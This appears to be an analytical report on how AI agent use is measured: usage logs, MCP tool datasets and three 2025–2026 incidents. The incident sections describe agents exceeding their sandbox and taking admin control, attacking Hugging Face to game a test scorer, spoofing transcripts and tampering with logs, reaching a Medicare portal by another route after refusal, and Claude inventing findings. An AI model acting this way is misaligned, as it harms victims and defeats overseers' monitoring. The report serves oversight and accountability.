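Coding then accounts for 10 of 100 tasks, or 10%. But it accounts for 2,000 of 2,450 calls, or about 82%. Suppose also that one programmer set all the coding tasks while 90 people made one booking each, and that the model processes 20,000 tokens per coding call and 5,000 per booking call. The same day's log then gives four answers:

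| Unit of count | Coding | Booking | Coding's share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Users | 1 | 90 | 1% |
| Tasks | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Tool calls | 2,000 | 450 | 82% |
| Tokens | 40 million | 2.25 million | 95% |

Of the four measures, tokens are a good guide to computing costs, calls show how many chances the agent had to do something wrong, and tasks are closest to what people wanted done.

The unit also affects measured trends. If coding agents became more thorough and made 400 calls per task, coding's share of calls would rise from 82% to 90%, even if users requested no more coding than before.

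Aubakirova and colleagues found that programming prompts on OpenRouter were three to four times as long as general-purpose ones. If programming makes up half of all tokens and its requests are three to four times as long as the rest, it makes up only about 20% to 25% of requests. The rise in programming's share of tokens could therefore reflect longer prompts as well as more programming, and the study doesn't separate the two.

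Counting queries has the opposite problem, because it gives small and large jobs equal weight. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) compared sessions that began with nearly identical queries in two other Perplexity products, Search and an agent called Computer. Search worked on its own for 33 seconds per session and Computer for 26 minutes, but a count of opening queries would treat these sessions as the same amount of use.

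### Is computing work 30% or 58% of use?

Stein's study of public tools also compares earlier research on AI use, giving each source's share of "computer and mathematical" work, a category in the US government's classification of occupations. Stein converted several studies' categories to fit this classification, so the numbers need checking against the originals.

| Source | Stein's figure | What the study counted | What other published figures show |
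|---|---:|---|---|
| OpenRouter | 58.0% | Tokens | Over 50% for programming in late 2025 |
| Claude API | 51.7% | API records | 51.7% in *Who Uses AI?* |
| Claude.ai | 36.0% | Conversations | 32.3% in *Who Uses AI?* |
| Comet | 30.4% | Agentic queries | 29.6% from users in digital technology, but 3.7% for programming |

The Comet figure is the most misleading of the four. Yang and colleagues inferred each user's occupation from a sample of that person's queries and found that people in digital technology made 29.6% of agentic queries. Stein mapped those occupation groups to the US classification and got 30.4%. But both figures classify queries by the user's occupation rather than by the task. If a software engineer asks Comet to book a flight, the query counts as computer and mathematical work. Even if people in digital technology made all the programming queries, programming would account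 for only about one in eight of their queries.

The OpenRouter figure is closer to the original, but Aubakirova and colleagues never give 58% for programming in their text. Stein mapped the study's task categories to the nearest occupation group, and the 58% may combine programming with another category, such as technology. Stein also cites the figure as evidence of what developers use agents for, but it covers all kinds of requests, including those that involved no tools.

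The two Claude figures come from Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. Its January report (Anthropic, 2026) analysed anonymised transcripts from November 2025, the date Stein gives for both figures. *Who Uses AI?* (2026), a study of how the choice of platform affects estimates of AI use by occupation, also reports 51.7% for the API but gives 32.3% for Claude.ai.

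The figures may differ because they come from different dates. *Who Uses AI?* labels its figures as the fifth wave of the index, and The Decoder describes the report on February 2026 data as the fifth. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that between August 2025 and February 2026 the share of computer and mathematical tasks fell by 18% on Claude.ai and rose by 14% in the API. A fall from 36.0% to 32.3% on Claude.ai would fit that trend. An API share of 51.7% in both November and February would fit it less well, so one of the two studies may have misdated that number.

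The gap between Claude.ai and the API is still the best evidence in the table of a difference between users, because Anthropic analysed both with the same method. Consumers use Claude.ai, while Anthropic says the API data mostly covers businesses. But some of the gap probably comes from counting requests on the API and conversations on Claude.ai. A program may send many requests to finish one coding task, whereas a person may do the whole task in one conversation.

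The six-point gap between OpenRouter and the Claude API means very little, because either of two differences in method could easily account for it. One study counts tokens and uses a Google classifier, while the other counts records and uses Claude to classify them.

Comet's users seem to want different things from the agent. Its programming share of 3.7% is so far below the others that classification errors are unlikely to explain the gap. Comet is much less technical than Claude.ai by the studies' task counts, though it looks only a little less technical in Stein's table.

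### Agents that switch models

An agent can use several models in one session. The bookkeeper's product might use a cheap model from one company to read the invoice and a more capable model from another to decide whether to pay it. Each provider would then hold only its own part of the session and might not know about the rest.

*Demand for LLMs* (2025), an earlier study of OpenRouter's data, notes that developers can also name a fallback model to use in specified circumstances. If the first model were unavailable, the agent could carry on with another company's model, and the first provider could wrongly conclude that the agent had stopped working.

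OpenRouter can record both halves of a task if both requests pass through it. But a developer might use OpenRouter for a cheap model that reads an invoice, and buy access to the expensive model that decides whether to pay it directly from that model's maker. OpenRouter's log would then show only that the invoice was read.

Combining logs from several companies would fill some of these gaps, but it would also create duplicates. If an agent sends a request to Claude through OpenRouter and updates a Jira task based on the response, OpenRouter, a model provider and Atlassian each have a record of the same action. A monitor who added up the three logs would count it three times. To remove the duplicates, the monitor would need an identifier that all three companies had recorded, and none of the published studies shares one.

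### Models bought through cloud platforms

Many businesses get their models from a cloud company they already use for storage and computing. The cloud company receives the requests, runs the model and bills the customer. The model's developer may receive only total usage figures, depending on its contract with the cloud company.

Anthropic's Economic Index covers Claude.ai and the "first-party" API, which Anthropic sells directly. Its API percentages therefore don't describe customers who use Claude through a reseller, and those customers could use it differently. For example, a bank that must keep its data with an approved cloud company might do more financial work and less programming than a typical API customer. We can't correct for this without knowing how much of Claude's use goes through resellers and what those customers do.

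Use of open models, which anyone may download and run, is even more scattered because many companies can host the same model. OpenRouter's study also doesn't cover use on people's own hardware, and Aubakirova and colleagues warn that this particularly affects small models.

### What companies keep

A company can use its logs to answer later questions only if it kept the relevant information, and companies often keep less about the content of a request than about its size and timing. OpenRouter's classifier processes text in memory and passes on only category totals, which protects users and still lets OpenRouter report that programming is growing. But if a regulator wanted to know how many requests in the past year involved paying an invoice, OpenRouter couldn't rerun the classifier with a new category on text it hadn't stored.

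The same problem affects metadata. OpenRouter did not record whether developers had offered tools to a model until September 2025, so Aubakirova and colleagues left that measure out of their study.

How long a company keeps its logs also matters. If it deletes prompts after a month and a firm discovers a fraudulent payment after two, the investigator will find only whatever metadata remains. Neither OpenRouter's study nor Atlassian's post states how many days the company keeps its records. OpenRouter and Perplexity let users limit what the company does with their data, so retention may differ between customers of the same product.

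A company may still hold data that it excluded from a study. Perplexity left out people who had opted out of retention for model training, but it may still hold some of their records for other purposes, such as security. To find out whether an investigation is possible, a monitor has to establish, for each product and type of contract, whether the company stores content or only metadata, when it deletes each, and whether it keeps suspicious requests for longer. Monitors can rarely learn any of this from published usage statistics.

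### People and accounts

Companies usually count accounts rather than people. A programmer might use Comet through a business account at work and a personal account at home. Yang and colleagues' study would include only the personal account, so it might record the programmer as someone who mainly shops and watches videos. A whole company can also share one account. Aubakirova and colleagues point out that a business may combine activity from several regions under one billing address, which would place all of its use in one country.

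Someone can also hide misuse by dividing a fraud between several accounts. The company could link the accounts through a shared payment card or internet address if it recorded those details. If the accounts were with different companies, no company could link them from its own log.

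## Three incidents and how long they took to come to light

Usage statistics summarise what many agents did, whereas an incident investigation starts from one harmful act. Somebody has to find the record of that act, understand it and tell the people affected. In three incidents from 2025 and 2026, the delays arose at different steps.

Hackers ran the GTG-1002 espionage campaign through Anthropic customer accounts. Agents that OpenAI was training and testing internally entered an Australian Medicare portal and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. A study of customer use, however large, would not have included these agents.

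| | GTG-1002 | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose agent | A customer's | OpenAI's, internal | OpenAI's, internal |
| When it acted | Start date unpublished | 19 June 2026, Australian time | 9–13 July 2026 |
| Who noticed first | Anthropic | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
| Record that showed it | Activity on Claude accounts | Records of past training and test runs | Hugging Face's own system records |
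| When the developer made the connection | From mid-September 2025 | By 12 August | 20 July |
| When the victim heard from the developer | During Anthropic's investigation | 10 September | 20 July |
| When the public heard | 13 November 2025 | 24 September | 16 July, with OpenAI named on 21 July |

### The espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected suspicious activity that it later attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code against roughly thirty organisations and succeeded against a small number. Anthropic spent about ten days working out the extent of the operation. The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack* reports that Anthropic banned the accounts, notified affected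 organisations and shared its findings with government agencies and industry partners.

Anthropic has not published the date of the first intrusion, so outsiders can't work out how long the campaign ran before anyone noticed. The public heard about it two months after it was detected.

Some security researchers criticised Anthropic's evidence. Underhill (2025), in *Inside the First AI-Driven Cyber Espionage Campaign*, reports the headline claim that AI performed up to 90% of the intrusion activity. The researchers doubted that attackers could get the model to do so much on its own. They also objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses and file fingerprints that other organisations can look for in their own logs. Without these, a company that suspected it had been a target could not check, and outside experts could not test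 the attribution to China. Anthropic shared its findings privately with agencies and partners, which may have helped them, but this doesn't resolve the complaint about public evidence.

Anthropic corrected its announcement, which originally claimed thousands of requests per second, to say thousands of requests, often several per second. In the full report, Anthropic also concedes that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. The 90% figure therefore measures how much of the activity Claude carried out, and is only weak evidence of how much of it succeeded. The targets' own records would be better evidence of that.

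### The Medicare portal

The agency Services Australia runs the statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance programme. An OpenAI model was searching for government spending per person on skin medicines in communities in Victoria, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful*. The model was supposed to use public statistics.

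Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal between about 4am and 5am on 19 June (still 18 June in universal time).

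OpenAI discovered this only after the Hugging Face attack in July prompted it to review its agents' past activity. Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August, at most 54 days after the access. OpenAI took another 29 days to tell Services Australia, and did so by emailing an address meant for tip-offs from the public.

The email arrived at 2.42am on 10 September, and the agency found it almost 36 hours later in its daily check of the inbox. Staff confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it nine days after the email arrived, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, Australian time.

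Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the breach might have gone undiscovered without its email. Albanese said investigators would examine why government systems had failed to detect the agent, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the hearing the company had learnt that it should inform those affected even when its information is incomplete.

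Accounts of what the agents did have also changed. In September, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles described their contact with three other Australian sites as entirely normal and limited to public information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But OpenAI later disclosed that agents had retrieved configuration information from a Victorian health reporting system, according to TechRadar's summary.

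OpenAI's descriptions of the Medicare access differ too. A spokesperson said the agent had accessed aggregate statistics and internal file names. The company's earlier email to Services Australia said the model had read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI and the government both say they have found no evidence of access to patient records.

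On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including one to consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents. It did not release the review's findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), so the public can't yet compare OpenAI's account with what Australian investigators found.

### The attack on Hugging Face

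In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. The company had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it intended to keep the agents isolated from the internet. OpenAI gives these dates in its technical report on the incident:

- **26 May:** An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board that agents had set up, along with cases of forbidden internet access.
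- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and the message board, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.
- **5 July:** After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of a shared internal service. OpenAI took the affected system offline, then resumed cyber tests on 7 July.
- **11–13 July:** Agents ran commands on 41 parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.
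- **17 July:** OpenAI, having read Hugging Face's public disclosure of the day before, contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.
- **19 July:** A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems.
- **20 July:** OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the attack and told Hugging Face.

Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion first. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July and told law enforcement. When it disclosed the intrusion publicly on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous AI agent was responsible but not whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

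OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack nine days after they entered Hugging Face's production systems, and partly by luck. Investigators found the evidence while looking into a 19 July alert about agents acting against OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI says that activity played no part in the Hugging Face attack.

### Having a log, searching it and recognising what it shows

OpenAI had records of the Medicare access from June, but nobody had searched them for this kind of behaviour. The review covered billions of training and test runs, and Information Age puts the amount of data at 50 petabytes. By the October hearing, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about its agents' activity. A company that keeps full records can still take months to find one serious event, particularly if it starts looking only after a different incident.

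The main problem before the Hugging Face attack was recognising the significance of the agents' activity, rather than finding it. OpenAI's responders examined relevant activity on 27 June and again on 5 July, and both times they found agents doing things they shouldn't. OpenAI says the importance of the agents' communication was not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response, and it accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

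The test setting probably made the incident harder to recognize. An agent taking a hacking test is supposed to attack things, so responders who trace an alert to the test can easily explain it as part of the test. Anthropic similarly could not distinguish real data theft from simulated theft in its sample of tool calls.

OpenAI claims the monitoring it uses on its public products would have flagged the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. If so, the company was watching its customers' agents more closely than some of its own, even though the internal agents had fewer safeguards. GTG-1002 is consistent with this, since Anthropic caught that campaign while monitoring customers. But three incidents are too few to establish a pattern, and nobody knows how many campaigns monitoring missed.

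By the last 29 days of the Medicare delay, OpenAI had searched the log and recognised the incident. It still had to decide when to tell Australia and whom to contact, so better monitoring would not have shortened this period.

### What investigators learned from full transcripts

A transcript records, in order, what an agent read, wrote and did during a run, and sometimes includes its written reasoning. A one-line summary of the Medicare run might have been "looks up spending on medicines", which describes the task accurately. Only the sequence of steps shows that the portal refused a request and the agent then found another way in.

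Sampling would probably have missed the run. If OpenAI had sampled one million of a billion runs at random, the chance of including this one would have been one in a thousand. Even if the sample had included it, a tool like Anthropic's could have dropped it as too rare.

Transcripts were also the main evidence about why agents attacked Hugging Face. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days working at OpenAI's premises for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep separate, had used the message board. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 agents took part in the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

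A count of messages or tool calls could have shown that something unusual was happening, but not what the agents were trying to do. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked. Greenblatt describes an effort over several days to trick the scorer into accepting cheats. Early accounts had said that the agents were looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's datasets (Fortune, 2026). The difference matters for prevention, because locking away the answers would not have removed the agents' reason to attack.

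The transcripts also show differences between agents that would not appear in a total. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and decided not to take part.

However, investigators can't assume that a transcript is accurate. noze reports that 7% of the transcripts examined were spoofed, and Greenblatt says the agents tried to tamper with logs. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out or misstate what led to an action. Investigators therefore need records that the agents could not alter.

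### What the target's own logs added

Hugging Face could reconstruct much of the attack without OpenAI's help. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company recovered more than 17,000 events. By the commentator Dubach's count, the daily totals in Hugging Face's timeline add up to 17,613 actions, starting at 02:28 UTC on 9 July, two days before the agents reached the company's production systems. From these records, Hugging Face could tell what had happened to its systems, but not which model was responsible or what its purpose was.

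On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the attack. During its own investigation, it had also found the same outside account and the network name of an OpenAI system. Each company had held part of the explanation for several days, and they made the connection within a day of sharing their evidence.

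In the Medicare case, the evidence came first from OpenAI's records, and Services Australia had to check it. OpenAI's email gave the agency enough information to look for the vulnerability, which the agency confirmed with its own tests. If the agency kept detailed enough portal records from June, it could in principle use them to check whether OpenAI's list of accessed files is complete.

### How independent the Hugging Face investigation was

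Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the companies corrected their accounts as evidence came in, for example by softening a claim about answer keys. He argues that dated corrections are a sign of honest reporting because readers can see what changed and why. That seems right, though a monitor who relied on the first public account would have had the motive wrong.

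METR and Redwood Research provided an outside check, which GTG-1002 never publicly received, but OpenAI controlled their access. One critic objected that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The investigators say that, apart from the redactions they noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

The investigation also covered only 26 June to 13 July, according to Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). That leaves out the observation of 26 May and the week in which OpenAI worked out that its agents were responsible. OpenAI's own report is the main public source on why the company took until 20 July to make the connection.

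## The UK AI Security Institute's count of 177,000 agent tools

Investigators of the three incidents relied on records that AI companies or the victims held. Lists of tools are easier to get because developers publish them. In March 2026 Stein used these lists to estimate what agents do, whichever company made their model. The project was part of a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the Bank of England.

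### From 73,338 candidates to 177,436 tools

Most developers of MCP servers share them on GitHub, a website for publishing code. Stein searched it for projects whose name, description, tags or README (the introductory page) contained "mcp server". The study included only projects with at least one star, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to find again. It also included servers from Smithery, a registry about ten times the size of the official MCP registry in February 2026.

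This produced 73,338 candidates. After removing duplicates and projects without stars, Stein had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the documentation and discard anything that wasn't a server or didn't clearly describe its tools. That left 19,388 servers, about 26% of the candidates. Claude also copied out the name and description of each of their 177,436 tools, roughly nine per server.

The dataset therefore contains the tools that developers documented, which may differ from the tools their code provides. Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, read the code instead and extracted 1.33 million tools, about twelve per server. Their total is larger than the Institute's 177,000 mainly because they searched far more widely, but some of the difference may come from tools that READMEs leave out.

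A documented tool may also not work. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) tested 400 servers from a registry, and only 195 ran. Requiring a star probably kept some broken servers out of Stein's dataset, but Stein's study didn't test whether the rest worked.

### How Claude labelled the tools

Claude labelled each tool by its direct impact, using categories from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The categories are action tools, perception tools (which access and read data) and reasoning tools (which analyse data or concepts). Claude also judged whether each server gives an agent access to a constrained environment, such as one company's software, or an unconstrained one, such as the open web. Stein calls tools on the first kind of server narrow-purpose and tools on the second kind general-purpose.

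| | Narrow-purpose example | General-purpose example |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Search Ticketmaster for tickets | Search the internet |
| Reasoning | Work through biomedical research questions | Check any website for accessibility problems |
| Action | Send cryptocurrency through Coinbase | Control a computer with mouse clicks |

The bookkeeper's `pay_invoice` would be a narrow-purpose action tool. Claude labelled each tool's direct impact separately, because a single server often mixes tools that read with tools that write. It labelled generality once per server and applied that label to every tool on the server.

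Claude also matched each tool to a task in O\*NET. The database has 18,796 tasks, too many for one prompt, so Claude first chose one of 12 broad fields, then one of about 33 groups within that field, then one of about 47 tasks within that group. The last two steps were less reliable. When Stein had GPT-5 repeat the exercise, its answers matched Claude's less than 70% of the time. Most of the study's results on tasks therefore use only the 12 fields or broad groups of occupations.

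### What a low kappa means

To check Claude's labels, fourteen people with master's degrees or doctorates in machine learning each labelled 100 tools or servers without seeing Claude's answers. This is a stricter test than asking whether a model's answer is acceptable, because people may accept an answer they wouldn't have chosen.

The table gives the results that Stein reports. The last column, calculated from the study's totals, shows how often someone would have matched Claude by always giving the most common label, assuming the sample resembled the full dataset.

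| Label | Agreement with Claude | Fleiss' kappa | Agreement from always giving the commonest label |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Direct impact of a tool | 81% | 0.7 | 51% |
| Direct impact of a server | 78% | 0.5 | 58% |
| Task field of a tool | 74% | 0.57 | 67% |
| Task field of a server | 78% | 0.32 | 68% |
| General or narrow purpose | 72% | 0.3 | 79% |

Kappa measures how much labellers agree beyond chance. It is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. A kappa of 0 means labellers agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree.

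Claude labelled 51% of tools as perception, 13% as reasoning and 36% as action. Two people assigning labels at random in those proportions would agree about 40% of the time (0.51² + 0.13² + 0.36²). The observed agreement of 81% gives a kappa of (0.81 − 0.40) ÷ (1 − 0.40), or about 0.68, close to the reported 0.7. The labels for direct impact are therefore fairly good.

The labels for general and narrow purpose are much weaker. Only about 21% of servers counted as general-purpose, so a person who answered "narrow" every time would have matched Claude more often than the labellers did. Their kappa is still above zero, so the labels carry some information. But people with relevant training often disagreed about which servers were general-purpose, which makes findings about general-purpose tools less certain.

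It isn't clear what the agreement figure of 0.32 for servers' task fields measures, because the main text presents it as agreement among the people and the appendix presents it as agreement with Claude. If the people disagreed this much with each other, the categories are part of the problem, and a better model wouldn't fix that part.

A low kappa also doesn't show whether a total is too high or too low. If Claude misclassified equal numbers of business tools as software and software tools as business, the errors would cancel out in the totals. If it mostly misclassified business tools as software, software's share would be too high.

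### Two very different figures for software

Software development and other IT work account for 67% of the tools in Stein's dataset, and servers that mainly offer such tools account for 90% of server downloads. Business management, finance and customer service come next, with 18% of tools but only 5% of server downloads. Stein concludes that agents currently mainly speed up technical work rather than automate tasks across the wider economy.

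Tang and colleagues found almost the reverse for published tools, with 85% outside software development. They sorted tools by the operation they perform, while Stein sorted them by the kind of work they support. Stein's IT category is broad, covering designing, implementing and maintaining "diverse information technology systems". A tool that looks up a database record could plausibly go there, or into a category for whatever the record describes.

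The two studies also drew on different servers. Tang and colleagues used 17 marketplaces, several of them Chinese. Their figure shows that software's share of published tools depends heavily on the categories and the sample. It doesn't contradict the 90%, which concerns downloads. Anyone who quotes the 67% should say which definition it uses.

The stakes ratings need similar care. Stein found that most action tools support medium-stakes occupations, such as computer systems administration. Finance has more high-stakes action tools, including payment tools, than the pattern fitted across occupations predicts. But that pattern explains only about 3% of the variation between occupations, so it is a poor guide to the number expected in finance. An occupation can also have a higher stakes rating than the task a tool performs. Medical tools in the dataset, for instance, help process images but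 do not authorise prescriptions.

### The rise of action tools

Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, which is the study's best-known result. The starting value is less certain than the later one. Stein's summary on the institute's website gives it as 24%. Monthly downloads were only about 80,000 in January 2025, compared with 14 million about a year later, so a single popular package could have shifted the early percentages considerably.

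Action tools still make up only 36% of the published tools in the dataset, and perception tools make up 51%. The 65% figure for action tools therefore mainly reflects which servers people download. Stein attributes the rise to tools that let agents operate a web browser or a whole computer.

The shift was even larger among official servers, those published by registered companies such as PayPal and Google, where action tools rose from 21% to 71% of downloads. Official servers provide only about 5% of the tools in the dataset but received 45 million of the 78 million downloads, so the trend isn't confined to hobbyists' projects.

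General-purpose tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, although their share of published servers stayed close to 21%. Stein reports that 94% of downloads of general-purpose servers involved action capabilities, and infers that potentially consequential actions increasingly happen where agents face the fewest constraints. The 94% is less striking because the study labels a whole server as an action server if it has even one action tool. A browser server would count because it can click buttons, even if most people used it to read web pages.

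### Servers that AI helped to write

The number of public tools grew 36-fold, from about 4,900 in January 2025 to 177,000 in February 2026. AI coding agents probably contributed to this growth. Stein checked each project's first month on GitHub for signs of these agents and found them in 6% of new servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026. Across the whole period, 28% of servers showed such signs, and Claude was the most common assistant.

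A project counted as AI-assisted if it had any one of four signs: a line crediting an AI tool as co-author, a settings file for a coding agent, a contribution from a known AI account, or a mention of an AI tool in the notes programmers write when they change code. The method misses developers who paste in code from a chatbot. Stein compared it with Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, on 197 projects. Pangram flagged the READMEs of 85 projects, and only 24 of those had at least one of the four signs. However, the two methods measure different things, since a programmer can write the code and have AI write the documentation.

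The method can also count too many servers. Many MCP servers are built for use with Claude Code, so a programmer might write "add installation guide for Claude Code" without having used AI. Such mentions were the most common sign in the comparison, appearing in 37 of the 55 flagged projects. Some coding agents also add the co-author line automatically, which makes their work easier to detect than that of other agents. The rise from 6% to 62% is too large to dismiss, but the exact percentages and the ranking of assistants are uncertain.

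### What a download counts

Stein used download data from NPM (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python), the two main repositories for distributing MCP servers as packages. Stein could match only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers in the dataset (20%) to download data, so the download percentages leave out the rest, including any that people use only remotely.

Download counts are also unreliable. npm's explanation of its statistics, *numeric precision matters*, says that its counts include downloads by automated build servers, mirrors (other sites that redistribute packages) and robots that download every package for analysis. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* calls download counts "highly inaccurate", partly because installers keep and reuse local copies. PyPI Stats adds that mirrors may hide downloads of popular packages and inflate those of rare ones.

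Download counts also depend on how people run their agents. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) notes that agents often start local servers with `npx` or `uvx`. These commands can fetch a package and run it in one step. Suppose one programmer keeps a browser server on a laptop and uses it in 200 sessions. Another runs 200 sessions in the cloud, each on a new virtual machine that fetches the package again. The first might add one download and the second 200, for the same amount of use. If more people moved their coding agents to the cloud, downloads would rise faster than use.

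Stein acknowledges that the data may mostly show which tools developers try out, rather than which they use routinely. But the study's abstract describes the rise from 27% to 65* as a share of "total usage", and later papers, including *Detecting Shadow AI*, repeat the claim without the warning. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) also describes a shift to "high-stakes action tools", even though Stein found that most action tools support medium-stakes work.

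### One install counted as ten uses

Downloads are recorded for whole servers, but the labels for direct impact apply to individual tools. Stein therefore counts each download of a server as one use of every tool on it.

Suppose an accounting server has one tool that reads invoices and nine action tools that create, change or pay them. A thousand people install it, and their agents only read invoices. The method would count 1,000 uses of the reading tool and 9,000 uses of the action tools. Action tools would make up 90% of estimated use, even though no agent used them.

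The same rule can create a false trend. Suppose the only server available in January has a single reading tool and gets 1,000 installs. In February it gets another 1,000, and the accounting server gets 1,000 as well. The estimated share of action tools would jump from zero to 82% (9,000 of 11,000 uses), although no agent had written anything. The rule can also understate the share of action tools, since people might install a server with nine reading tools only for its one writing tool.

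Playwright, a widely used browser server, has 32 tools according to *SemaClaw* (2026). If its documentation listed all of them, each install would count as 32 uses, while an install of a server with one tool would count as one. Browser servers could therefore strongly affect the action share just because they split their work into many small tools. Counting by tool has much less effect on the finding about software, which accounts for 90% of downloads by server and 94% by tool.

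Downloads are also concentrated in a few servers. The top 1% of servers account for 79.3% of downloads on NPM (13 servers) and 42.9% on PyPI. Stein recognises that a wrong label on one of these servers could change the overall result by several percentage points. Thousands of wrong labels on obscure servers would barely change it. A person could recheck the 13 NPM servers by hand in an afternoon, which would improve the accuracy of the download figures more than a larger random sample would.

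### Tools that changed after publication

Stein did not track changes to individual servers. The study used documentation from 1 October 2025 for servers created before that month, and from 1 February 2026 for newer ones.

This could distort the trend. If a server began in December 2024 with one reading tool and added nine action tools the following summer, the dataset would treat it as having had all ten from the start, making the early share of action tools too high. If it instead added them in November 2025, they would never enter the dataset, and the later share would be too low. Both errors would make the rise look smaller than it was. Servers that dropped action tools or added reading tools would have the opposite effect.

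So the missing history doesn't by itself suggest that the rise is exaggerated. The rule for counting installs is a bigger concern, because it could greatly exaggerate the rise and nothing in the download data would correct for this.

### A partial check from Smithery

Smithery publishes how often people use servers through its platform, including remote servers that nobody downloads. Stein compared its totals for January to August 2025 with the package downloads. According to the main text, IT tools made up 80% of uses on Smithery and 90% of downloads, so the sample was "slightly biased towards developers".

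The appendix lists IT at 65% for Smithery, with 75% in brackets, and neither figure matches the 80% in the text. If 65% is the right figure to compare, the bias is 25 percentage points, which is too large to call slight. Scientific research and technical analysis make up 23% of the Smithery column, with 6% in brackets, compared with 3% of server downloads.

Smithery's totals have no monthly breakdown, so they can't confirm the rise in action tools. They also count uses of a server, not of individual tools, so the study again assumes that each use involves every tool on the server. The comparison supports the broad claim that IT tools dominate on both platforms, but it provides very little evidence of what agents did with them.

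Even when downloads measure use badly, the publication of a tool can still give early warning that AI companies may add similar tools to their own products. An unofficial Google Calendar server appeared on GitHub on 5 December 2024. Anthropic added a calendar tool to its own product in April 2025, and OpenAI followed in August. This is only one example, and it doesn't show how many public tools are never followed by a similar tool from an AI company.

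### Where the downloads came from

Stein used the internet addresses that downloaded packages to estimate where people use agents. The data cover 528 Python servers with action tools, up to October 2025. NPM doesn't provide a similar breakdown.

The paper gives inconsistent results:

| | Main text | Comparison table | Conclusion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| United States | About 50% | 49.7% | 57% |
| China | About 5% | 11.0% | 5% |

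The paper may give two figures for China because its text covers servers with action tools, while its table covers all types of tool. That difference doesn't explain why the US share is higher in the conclusion. Until someone corrects the paper, "roughly half" is the safest description of the US share, and the Chinese share could be between 5% and 11%.

Even consistent figures would show the location of the computers that downloaded the packages, not the users. npm points out that some internet addresses belong to build servers, while others represent organisations with thousands of people. If a programmer in Kenya runs an agent in a US data centre, its downloads could be counted as American use. Stein also warns that PyPI's users are mostly Western, so the data may miss activity in countries where developers get packages from other sources.

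### Why a browser tool says little about its purpose

An agent with a "general-purpose action tool" could do almost anything a person can do at a computer, so the label doesn't show what the agent was asked to do. The bookkeeper's agent could use a browser tool to log in to the bank's website and pay the printer, but it could also use that tool to book a flight or read the news.

This also weakens the finding about software. By Stein's download-weighted figures, 92.0% of tool use belongs to computer and mathematical occupations, and 45.4% involves general-purpose tools. These shares total 137.4%, so at least 37.4% of estimated use must involve general-purpose tools that are classed as computer work but that people may be using for something else.

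Tools that run code are just as hard to interpret. *APEX-Harm* (2026), a safety test of agents in simulated workplaces, reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 made 8,700 tool calls in 180 runs, 87.6% of them to a tool for executing code. The agent used this tool for jobs such as searching files and inspecting spreadsheets, which other agents might do with separate tools. Stein's instructions to Claude classify running code as an action, so even calls that only read a spreadsheet would count towards the action share. A monitor would need the code itself, or records from the system it ran on, to distinguish reading from writing.

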